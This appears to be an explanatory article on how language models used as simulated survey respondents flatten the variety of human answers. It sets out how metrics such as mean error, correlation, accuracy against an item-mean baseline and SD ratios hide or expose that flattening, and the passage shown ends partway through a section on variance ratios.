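# How the choice of metric hides or exposes flattening in simulated human responses

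## Simulated respondents and what it means to flatten their answers

A simulated respondent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that answers survey questions in the role of a particular person. Political scientists, psychologists and market researchers use simulated respondents before, and sometimes instead of, human ones, because a model returns thousands of answers within minutes and at a fraction of the cost. In an early and influential version of the method, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person backstory for each of several thousand participants in American surveys and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, respond as each of them. Their paper, *Out of One, Many*, calls the result a "silicon sample".

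Simulated respondents have since spread beyond opinion research. *MatrAIx* (2026) offers about a million descriptions of people so that companies can test chatbots, websites and apps on simulated users. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also mentions simulated people as a source of training data for new AI systems. In each of these uses, the variety of the answers matters as well as their average. For example, a firm that tests a price rise on simulated customers who all react alike learns nothing about the minority who would leave.

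Simulated answers often have roughly the right average but too little variety. Whether researchers notice the shortfall depends largely on which statistic they use to compare simulated answers with human ones.

### How a simulated survey works

The researcher starts with a persona, the description of a person that the model receives. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) took 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and listed 31 facts about each one, including country, age, schooling, health, feelings about household income, and the person's own ratings of 21 values such as following traditions or caring for nature. Their sample prompt describes a 47-year-old Polish woman who copes on her present income and cares a great deal about equal treatment. A single question follows the description, "How worried are you about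 climate change?", with five possible answers from "Not at all worried" to "Extremely worried" and an instruction to return one of them word for word. A simple program then converts the answer into a number. Suchecki and Florès asked each persona 15 questions, each in a separate prompt that left out the other questions and answers, and collected about 210,000 answers from each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

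Studies simulate respondents in different ways. For Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), researchers added each answer to the prompt before the next question, so that a simulated respondent could stay consistent through the survey. Some studies use a broad persona, such as a demographic group, and repeat the same prompt many times. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports both this approach, with twenty calls for each group and question, and a shortcut in which the model gives the percentages for the whole group in one reply.

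Repeating a prompt is useful only if each answer is like a new random draw from the people who fit the persona. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this by sending GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same persona and question 50 times. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Real people who share a description disagree, so 50 calls of this kind may give little more information than one.

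The last step is to compare the simulated answers with real ones, which is a fair test only if the model has not seen the real answers. Suchecki and Florès left the 15 test questions out of the personas. Keeping results out of a model's training data is harder, because well-known surveys and experiments are widely described online and a model may simply reproduce their results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) raised this concern about earlier tests of digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Researchers build this kind of simulated respondent from one real person's data and compare its answers with that person's. To avoid the problem, the team ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, asking people and their twins the same questions. Pew Research Center began two of its three simulated surveys the day after the human ones closed, too early for the results to have entered any training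 data.

### Describing the answers to one question

An item is one question or scenario with a fixed set of possible answers. Its response distribution is the share of respondents who choose each answer. Suppose ten people answer an item on a scale from 1 to 5. One person picks 1, two pick 2, four pick 3, two pick 4 and one picks 5, so the response distribution is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1).

The mean is the ordinary average. It equals the sum of each answer multiplied by its share of the distribution: 1×0.1 + 2×0.2 + 3×0.4 + 4×0.2 + 5×0.1 = 3.

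The variance measures how far answers lie from the mean by averaging their squared distances from it, with each answer weighted by its share. Here that gives 0.1×4 + 0.2×1 + 0.4×0 + 0.2×1 + 0.1×4 = 1.2. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, about 1.1, and is easier to interpret because it is in scale points. If all ten people had picked 3, the mean would still be 3, but the variance and SD would be zero.

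The cumulative distribution is a running total of the shares, from the lowest answer upwards. In the example it is (0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0), and the third number means that 70% of people answered 3 or lower.

In symbols, with pₖ for the share of respondents who choose answer k:

- mean: μ = Σ k·pₖ
- variance: σ² = Σ pₖ·(k − μ)²
- cumulative distribution: F(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The cumulative distribution makes sense only when the answers have an order. The mean and variance also require the answers to be evenly spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. For an item such as "Which party did you vote for?", any numbering of the answers is arbitrary, so only the share of respondents giving each answer is meaningful.

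### Four forms of flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, used "flatten" to mean the loss of differences within a social group, as when a model answering as "a woman" does not reflect the differences between Black women and white women. They compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants. More broadly, flattening is any loss of human variety in simulated answers. It takes four forms, which can occur together or alone.

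Spread is compressed when simulated answers lie too close to their mean, giving them a smaller standard deviation than human answers. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found this in an early test of ChatGPT on political opinions. *Beyond Averages* (2026) describes the same pattern in shopping decisions. Several models could identify which combinations of brand and promotion people found more attractive, but the paper concludes that the models behaved much like predictors of a single value for each combination.

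Unused answers are options that some people choose but simulated respondents almost never do. In the European data of Suchecki and Florès, 20.1% of people were "Not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1% of simulated respondents. Answers can go unused even when the spread is not compressed. On a question about trust in other people, with answers from 0 to 10, Gemini gave the same number 43% of the time, while the most common human answer accounted for 19%. Yet Gemini's answers had a larger variance than the human ones, because the few numbers it did return were far apart.

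A distribution with two separate peaks is bimodal. It loses its second peak when one of two opposed camps disappears or both merge into a middle group. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an explicit bimodal target on a five-point scale, with half the answers at one end and half at the other. In 200 calls, the model returned the same end every time. Because every call used the same prompt, the result does not prove that a simulated public must lose its camps. A thousand personas, half Democrats and half Republicans, may still produce two peaks, but the split has to come from the personas.

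The form of flattening closest to the original sense of the word leaves too little variety inside a group. Imagine two parties of equal size. Among real voters, 80% of one party and 20% of the other support a law, so overall support is 50%. If every simulated member of the first party supports the law and every simulated member of the second opposes it, overall support is still 50%, but there is no disagreement within either party. Anthis and colleagues warn of this combination of variety across groups and uniformity within them. Suchecki and Florès measured something similar at a much more detailed level, using personas that each contained 31 facts. Those facts left 81% of the variance in human answers unexplained. In the simulated answers, the unexplained variance was only about a quarter of the human variance for Gemini and 15% for GPT-5-mini.

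Researchers still disagree about what causes flattening. Wang and colleagues blame the basic training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text and so discourages a range of acceptable answers. This explanation is incomplete, because a model does best on this objective when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, including those of minority answers. Jang and colleagues point to the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant that follows instructions. In all three model families they compared, the assistant version was further from the requested distributions than the raw version, although the raw versions were not reliable either.

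### Flattening is not bias

Bias, in the sense that matters here, is a wrong average. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) draws the same line, treating the mean of simulated behaviour and its variance as separate things that can each go wrong. (Anthis and colleagues use "bias" a little differently, for systematic errors about particular social groups.)

Two questions from the European data show that bias and crowding can occur separately. On satisfaction with life, both models had little bias, with average answers within a tenth of a human standard deviation of the human average. But their answers were much more crowded, with the most popular answer accounting for 45% of Gemini's responses and 42% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 27% of the human ones. On trust in other people, Gemini's average was more than half a standard deviation too low, but its answers, as noted above,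 were more widely spread than the human ones.

The two problems often occur together. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which a player asks for any number of points from 11 to 20, receives them, and earns 20 more by asking for exactly one point less than the opponent. People's choices vary widely, with 17 in the middle. The models in that experiment almost always chose 19 or 20, so their answers were too high on average and far too uniform.

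The distinction affects how researchers can correct simulated answers. If a researcher knows that the answers average half a point too high, subtracting half a point from each will correct the mean. But this won't change the spread or restore a viewpoint missing from the answers.

### A split public and three simulators

An invented example makes it easier to compare measures. Respondents rate a proposed law from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The human public, H, is deeply divided. Three simulators, A, B and C, generate answers meant to match those of H.

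| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (humans) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Simulator A | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Simulator B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simulator C | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

Simulator A merges the two opposing camps into a neutral majority, though few of the humans are neutral. Its answers are less spread out than the humans', but it still uses every option. Simulator B gives every answer the same share. Its answers are varied, but a program that picked answers at random without reading the question would produce the same distribution. Simulator C keeps both camps and the small middle group, but its strong supporters far outnumber its strong opponents, while the real public splits evenly between the two.

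Simulator A would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the country is divided, and C would mislead someone who wants to know which side is ahead. The usual measures don't establish which simulator is best, because each of the three comes first, or ties for first, on at least one of them.

### Matching means, distributions and individuals

The four distributions show how many respondents gave each answer but not who gave it, which is a serious gap for some purposes. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which simulated answers can be faithful to human ones. Item-mean fidelity requires the average simulated answer to an item to equal the average human answer. Distributional fidelity requires the simulated answers to have the same spread and shape around that average as the human answers. Individual fidelity requires each simulated respondent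 to differ from the average in the same way as the real person it stands for.

Shuffling simulated answers among respondents can reduce individual fidelity without changing the mean or distribution. Suppose four people answer 1, 1, 5 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their digital twins give the same answers in the same order. If the twins' answers are then reassigned in the order 5, 5, 1, 1, the mean is still 3 and the distribution is the same, but every prediction is off by 4 points, the largest possible error.

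Ahn and colleagues ran this test on the digital twins from Peng and colleagues. When each twin was paired with the correct person, the predictions accounted for 4.4% of the variance in how people's answers departed from the item average. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never rose above 0.04%. The twins therefore carried some information about the people they simulated, but not much.

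How much fidelity a study needs depends on its purpose. Estimating average support for a law requires only the item mean, while studying polarisation requires the distribution of answers. A company that wants a twin of a particular customer needs that individual's answers. Argyle and colleagues aimed to reproduce the answers of groups, and said their method did not imply that a model could simulate a specific individual. Flattening affects the distribution and individual answers rather than the item mean, so a study that compares only averages cannot detect it. Most of the studies that Ahn and colleagues reviewed compared only averages.

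## Mean agreement and correlation, and why they miss flattening

Studies that compare averages usually measure either the distance between the simulated and human averages or the correlation between them. Papers often report either result as "agreement" with people.

### Mean error

The mean error for an item is the distance between its simulated and human means:

mean error = |simulated mean − human mean|

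In the invented example, the divided public H has a mean of 3. Simulators A and B also average 3, so they tie for best with a mean error of 0, even though most of A's answers are neutral. C averages 3.6 and comes last with an error of 0.6, although it is the only simulator that keeps both camps.

With many items, researchers average the errors, often after dividing each by the standard deviation of the human answers so that long and short scales count equally. On this measure, Peng and colleagues' digital twins missed the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average.

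The vertical bars in the formula remove any minus sign. Without them, an item whose simulated mean is half a point too high would cancel out one whose mean is half a point too low, and a simulator that is wrong on every item could have an average error of zero.

### Two kinds of correlation

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means a perfect rising line. For human values h and simulated values s, with averages h̄ and s̄:

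r = Σ(h − h̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

The meaning of r depends on what the lists contain. A correlation across items pairs the human mean for each item with the simulated mean. It is high when the items that people rate highly also get high simulated ratings. A correlation across people uses one item and pairs each person's answer with that of their digital twin. It is high when people who give high answers have twins who do the same. The invented example yields neither correlation, because it has only one item and no record of who gave which answer.

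Suppose a simulator moves every item mean 70% of the way towards the middle of a five-point scale:

simulated mean = 3 + 0.3 × (human mean − 3)

| Item | Human mean | Simulated mean | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.55 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.45 | 1.05 |

The correlation across these items is exactly 1, even though the human means span 3 points, the simulated means span only 0.9, and the average error is 0.7. Someone who saw only the simulated means would conclude that the public has only mild views on all of these items.

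If s = a + b·h, with b greater than 0, then s − s̄ = b(h − h̄). The constant a drops out, and b cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the correlation formula. Correlation is therefore the same whether a simulator squeezes the human means, stretches them or moves them all up by a point.

The same thing happens across people. If five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their twins answer 2.4, 2.7, 3, 3.3 and 3.6, r is again 1. Rounding the twins' answers to whole numbers gives 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and r is still 0.89, even though three of the five twins now give the same answer. A high correlation across people is good evidence that the twins are in roughly the right order, but no evidence that they differ from one another as much as the people do.

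### Moral judgments and a correlation of 0.95

An early and widely noticed result used a correlation across items. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, after showing it 16 others. Its ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, had a correlation of 0.95 with average human ratings. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), Kurt Gray, a psychologist on the team, wondered whether researchers would still need to put such questions to people.

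The paper itself called the result one anecdote and warned that a language model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse many people's judgments into the most common one. It also reported correlations above 0.93 for each gender and age group, but these are weak evidence that the model captured differences between groups. If men and women rank the scenarios in nearly the same order, one set of ratings will correlate highly with both.

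Fairly rough simulated ratings can also correlate highly with human ratings if the scenarios range widely, for example from cruelty to heroism. Suppose the simulated means equal the human means plus random errors. If the human means have a standard deviation of v across items, and the errors have a standard deviation of e, then r is about v/√(v² + e²). When e is 1 point and v is 3 points, r is 0.95. If v drops to 1 point and e stays the same, r falls to 0.71.

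Matthew Grizzard's team at Ohio State University later tested the same version of GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o against average ratings from 940 people. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the university's summary of the team's paper in *Scientific Reports*, says that the correlations were again high, but that model and human ratings clearly differed on 52 of the 60 scenarios. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions too favourably and bad actions too harshly. This stretched the human averages rather than squeezing them, and neither change affects correlation.

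The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 scenarios, one gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the average human ratings took 57 different values. So scenarios that people judged quite differently often received the same score from a model. This comparison probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because an average over many people can fall between whole numbers, while a single rating is usually a round number.

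This clumping is across scenarios, which is different from a loss of variety across people. A model could give 60 different scores to 60 scenarios and still give the same score every time it was asked about a particular scenario. A model with only nine distinct averages could still produce realistic disagreement about each scenario.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, provide data on variety across people. They collected new human ratings for 30 of the original scenarios and compared them with ratings from several models. Here are five of the scenarios, with ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

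| What the person did | Human mean | Human SD | Model mean | Model SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 1.46 | 3.70 | 0.14 |
| Kept his wife from leaving home or seeing others | −3.00 | 1.65 | −3.98 | 0.04 |
| Housed a very unwell sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 1.17 | 3.89 | 0.04 |
| Copied a classmate's answers in a final exam | −2.24 | 1.71 | −3.80 | 0.17 |
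| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | 1.80 | −3.90 | 0.04 |

Across these five scenarios, the model's mean ratings correlate with the human means at 0.99 and differ from them by about 1 point on average. But the model's ratings show almost none of the disagreement found among people. The correlation would be the same if the model's standard deviations matched the human ones, because it is calculated only from the means.

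Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original paper's comparison in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, using 144 scenarios, half of them newly written, and 727 people. Correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. When the researchers split the human sample in half at random, the average ratings of the two halves differed by 0.23 points, and the difference was statistically significant in all 1,000 splits. This partly answers Grizzard's team, because it shows that a significant gap between a model and people is not enough to show that the model is badly wrong.

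The size of the gap still matters. GPT-5's ratings did not lean significantly in either direction, but their root mean squared error was 1 point. For Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, it was about 0.75. Both errors are several times larger than the 0.23-point gap between halves of the human sample, although that gap was calculated somewhat differently.

The results also show that the two measures can favour different models. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, while Qwen had the smallest squared error. On questions about family life in 32 countries, GPT-4.1's averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the human averages, against 0.50 for Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. But Llama's mean squared error was lower, at 0.34 against 0.43.

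### A baseline that knows nothing about the person

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents, 52 of which used simulated answers empirically. Of those 52, 35 checked only item means, 11 examined the distribution of answers, and 6 compared simulated answers with each participant's own answers to several questions. All six summarised the comparison as an average error or level of agreement. None compared its result with an item-mean baseline, which predicts the average human answer to each item for every person.

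That omission matters because the baseline can score well without any information about the person. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 2, 3 and 4, and one person answers 1, 4 and 5. The averages correlate with that person's answers at 0.96. Each average is also only 1 point off, on a scale where the largest possible error is 4.

Ahn and colleagues compared the baseline with published simulations in four datasets. They calculated each item mean from other participants, so that nobody's own answer could influence the prediction for that person. The datasets were:

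- the Megastudy, their name for the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues
- Twin-2K-500, the survey that supplied the personas for those studies
- ANES, a long-running American election survey, with the GPT-3 answers from Argyle and colleagues
- SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, with answers from a model fine-tuned (given further training) on 170 of them and tested on the other 40

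| Dataset | Model | Model accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Variance explained after removing item means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its exact definition differs between datasets, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The baseline is more accurate in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The last column shows the squared correlation between the person's answer and the simulated one after Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human item mean from both. These figures are low, but across items in the Megastudy, the simulated and human means correlate at 0.774.

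The baseline shows that a simulation can reach about 75% accuracy without distinguishing one person from another, so a score of that size is not evidence that a persona has worked. The baseline is useful as a comparison, but it is not a substitute for the models because it requires human answers to the question under study. The models did not receive those answers, and someone who has them already knows the average.

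Accuracy of this kind can even favour flattening. Here accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale. For the divided public H, a simulator that answers 3 for everyone is 2 points off for 80% of people, 1 point off for 16% and exactly right for 4%. Its average error is 1.76 points out of a possible 4, so its accuracy is 0.56. A simulator that reproduces H's distribution perfectly but assigns the answers to people at random has an average error of 1.96 points and a lower accuracy of 0.51, even though it preserves both camps, which the first simulator erases.

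This is because a cautious guess near the middle avoids the largest errors. Good statistical predictions also tend to stay near the middle. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) used European survey data on attitudes to AI to compare four language models with conventional prediction methods trained on real answers to the same questions. The conventional methods predicted individuals best and came close to the human means, but their predictions were much less spread out than the real answers.

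### Why two studies of the same twins disagree

The choice of measure largely explains an apparent contradiction in research on digital twins. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans each spend about two and a half hours answering some 500 questions. They built twins from the answers and found them promising. Peng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested twins built from the same survey records on new questions and found their performance disappointing.

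Toubia and colleagues used the same kind of accuracy score, which gives a yes-or-no answer 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. They also asked participants to answer 88 questions again, and the participants reproduced their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins scored about 72%, or 88% of the human figure.

The twins nearly match a second interview by that standard, but most of this apparent success required no knowledge of the individual. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, a baseline that predicted each item's mean answer for everyone reached 92.6% of the human figure, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

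Peng and colleagues also reported accuracy, and theirs was slightly higher, at 74.8%. They reached a harsher verdict because they compared it with simpler alternatives:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

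Random answers score so well because accuracy gives partial credit for being close. If a person's true answer is at the middle of the scale, a random guess is on average a quarter of the scale away, and even if it is at one end, the average distance is half the scale. The full record, about 128,000 characters long, added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with 14 demographic facts.

The record did improve the correlation across people. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic information might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point in both cases, but only the second pair is in the right order. For one outcome in their data that comes close to this pattern, the full record raised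 the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Across all outcomes, however, the average correlation was only 0.197. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier project by Joon Sung Park's team, which built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation. Park's team calculated it across questions for each participant, so the model could raise its score by predicting which questions get high answers from nearly everyone.

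Any extra difficulty in the new questions cannot explain much of the disagreement. The twins were no less accurate on them than on the original test, and once Ahn and colleagues removed the item means, the two sets of results were almost equally weak.

Human inconsistency does not fully explain the digital twins' failure to capture individual differences. Using the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61% of the variance in people's departures from the item mean was stable over time. The twins captured about 9% of that stable variance.

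### When averages are enough

Even if simulated respondents flatten variation, they can be adequate for a study whose conclusions depend only on averages, as long as the simulated averages are accurate enough. Those averages must also be accurate for new questions, since there is little point in simulating answers that researchers already have.

Population means are the simplest case. Peng and colleagues expressed the error in their twins' averages as an equivalent human sample size. The mean answer of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the human answers. The twins' average error of 0.352σ corresponds to a squared error of about 0.12σ², which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people. The formula gives about eight people, and even that is too high, because squaring an average error gives a smaller number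 than averaging the squared errors.

A sample of that size might help a researcher choose between drafts of a questionnaire, but it is too small to estimate national support for a law reliably. Adding more twins would not reduce the error much, because most of it comes from the model. A random sample of 1,000 people, by comparison, would typically be off by about 0.03σ.

The evidence is better for ranking items. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2024) compared GPT-4 with individual people at rating how positive or negative words are in context, such as "mean" in the sense of "nasty" or of "average". The average rank correlation with published human averages was 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for an individual person. Researchers had to combine the ratings of about 11 people to do better than GPT-4 on this measure. A researcher who needs to sort words from unpleasant to pleasant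 before an experiment loses little by ignoring disagreement over each word.

A simulation can also rank social groups correctly when its averages are wrong. In the European data, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that several models largely preserved the ranking of age and education groups by general attitude to AI, even where they got the level of support wrong. Attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were much harder to reproduce. A simulation might therefore be good enough to identify the most sceptical age group but not to estimate how sceptical it is.

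Experiments depend on differences between averages, and language models have a mixed record of reproducing them. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had language models replace the participants in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. The models largely reproduced the original findings, often matching both the direction of an effect and its statistical significance. But the spread of their decisions frequently differed from the spread of human decisions, and they missed the extreme choices and multiple peaks in the human distributions.

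Other tests have gone less well. According to Peng and colleagues, the twins in the original Twin-2K-500 study reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, as if the question had a single correct answer. Three of the remaining eight produced the original result.

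Those six failures point to a weakness in the defence. Experiments compare averages, but researchers judge the difference against the spread of the answers. Suppose two groups of 50 people have means of 3.0 and 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, which gives 0.3/0.24 = 1.25, well below the usual threshold of about 2. If a simulator reproduces both means but halves the standard deviation, t doubles to 2.5, giving a false significant result even though the averages are correct. A study that uses simulated answers to estimate an effect should therefore rely on the difference in scale points rather than on a significance test or an effect size expressed in standard deviations.

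The accuracy of averages on new questions is also disputed. Schröder and colleagues reworded their 30 scenarios slightly, in ways that greatly changed the meaning. When someone cut off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him, the human average rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Dillion and colleagues (2026) object that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense, including one about an elderly mosquito trying to catch a lift. This criticism is fair for the set as a whole, but not for the beard example. Dillion and colleagues' own new scenarios were more natural, and correlations fell only slightly, from 0.97–0.98 on the original scenarios to 0.89–0.95 on the new ones. The defence therefore has reasonable support for ordinary questions in a familiar field.

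### Decisions that averages cannot support

Averages are not enough when a decision depends on how many people pass a threshold. Suppose only people who strongly support the proposed law, those who answer 5, will sign a petition for it. In the real public H, that is 40% of people. The figure is 2% in simulator A and 20% in B, although both have the correct mean. A campaign that relied on A would expect 20 signatures from every 1,000 people and could get 400. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in business planning, where a system's performance often depends on the full range of customers' and managers' decisions.

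The same problem arises when researchers study disagreement itself. In the five moral scenarios above, the human standard deviations lie between 1.17 and 1.80, so many people must differ from the average by a point or more. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely reflect these people. The correlation of 0.99 is irrelevant to a psychologist who wants to know which actions divide opinion.

Asking a model the same question many times does not fix flattening. In the 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues asked each of four models to rate every scenario 500 times and treated the ratings as a simulated population. This was consistently among the worst ways to reproduce the distribution of human ratings. They generally got closer by asking the model to estimate the standard deviation of human ratings, or the share of people who would choose each rating. But the best method varied by model, and Qwen gave usable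 shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The models evidently have some information about how much people disagree, but much of it is lost when they answer as individuals.

The same problem arises when developers use language models as raters, to label examples for training other models or to grade their answers. Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. A model that always outputs yes matches the majority and agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), so by this measure the model looks like a better rater than a human.

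Yet a system trained on its labels would have no information that 40% of people object to the reply. The studies by Schröder and colleagues and by Dillion and colleagues show that a model's ratings can track the human average closely while leaving out most of the disagreement. A developer who checks only agreement with the average or majority would not notice this loss. Both studies concern moral ratings, not labels for training or grading, so they do not show how often the loss happens in practice.

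## Variance ratios: measuring compressed spread

The simplest check for lost disagreement is to compare standard deviations. For each item, the researcher divides the simulated one by the human one:

SD ratio = SD of simulated answers / SD of human answers

A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio of 0 means that every simulated respondent gave the same answer. Values above 1 also occur, as with Gemini's answers about trust in other people. The variance ratio is the square of the SD ratio. In the invented example:

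| | Variance | SD | SD ratio | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (humans) | 3.36 | 1.83 | – | – |
| Simulator A | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Simulator B | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Simulator C | 3.00 | 1.73 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

By SD ratio, Simulator C ranks first despite having the worst mean error, and Simulator A ranks last by a wide margin despite tying for the best. Because a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on the other, some papers report both. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers in marketing research, reports the SD ratio alongside Glass's Δ, the gap between the simulated and human means in human standard deviations. Simulator C would have an SD ratio of 0.94 and a Glass's Δ of 0.33.

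Papers do not always distinguish the SD ratio from the variance ratio, and the difference is large when spread is low. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of simulating answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It reports that simulated answers keep an average of 24% or 23% of the human standard deviation, depending on the method. An SD ratio of 0.24 corresponds to only about 6% of the variance. For attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, the item with the most realistic spread, the paper reports that the first method preserved 70% of the variance. If that figure is actually an SD ratio, the variance ratio is 0.49; otherwise, the SD ratio is 0.84. All the ratios below are SD ratios.

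### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

Bisbee and colleagues made compressed spread widely known with a 2024 study in *Political Analysis*. They wrote a persona for each of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies (ANES) in 2016 or 2020, giving the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rated 16 groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The groups included the two parties, Muslims, Christians, immigrants and women.

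Bisbee and colleagues generated 30 simulated respondents for every real one, for a total of 3.6 million ratings. They averaged the 30 for most comparisons but used only the first when calculating uncertainty. An average of 30 ratings varies less than a single rating, so using averages there would have made the compression look worse than it is.

Every simulated mean was within one human standard deviation of the real mean, and the order of the groups from coldest to warmest was largely right. But one standard deviation is a loose test. For the divided public H, any simulated mean from about 1.2 to 4.8 would pass on the 1-to-5 scale.

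The spread was much too small for some groups, especially racial and religious ones, but the differences between the parties were too large. Simulated Democrats felt warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats did, and errors of this kind were 10 to 20 points on the thermometer. A researcher relying on ChatGPT would have overestimated how hostile Americans were to their opponents and how alike they were within each camp.

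Political scientists often care less about averages than about which characteristics go with which opinions. Bisbee and colleagues therefore ran regressions on both the human and ChatGPT ratings, for 11 of the groups in each of the two years. Each regression coefficient estimates how much a rating changes with one characteristic, such as age, holding the others constant. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT's ratings, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those (about 15% of all the coefficients) had the opposite sign.

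Compression alone cannot produce that result. If ChatGPT had only moved every human rating the same proportion of the way towards the average, every coefficient would have shrunk by that proportion and none would have changed sign. The model came closest to the human coefficients for ideology. It tied ratings too strongly to party, and its coefficients for several other characteristics had the opposite sign to the human ones.

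The results were also unstable. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023, with a model update between the last two runs. By July, the coldest April ratings had become warmer and the warmest had become somewhat cooler. These problems appeared on what the researchers considered an easy test, with American politics, a famous survey, and elections that took place before the model's training data ended.

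### Spread in newer simulations

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but most later simulations have the same fault. Ahn and colleagues calculated the SD ratio for each item in the four datasets from the previous section:

| Dataset | Model | Items | Median SD ratio | Items with a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 133 | 0.63 | 94.7% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 0.58 | 83.7% |
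| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 528 | 0.49 | 92.4% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 4 | 0.99 | 50.0% |

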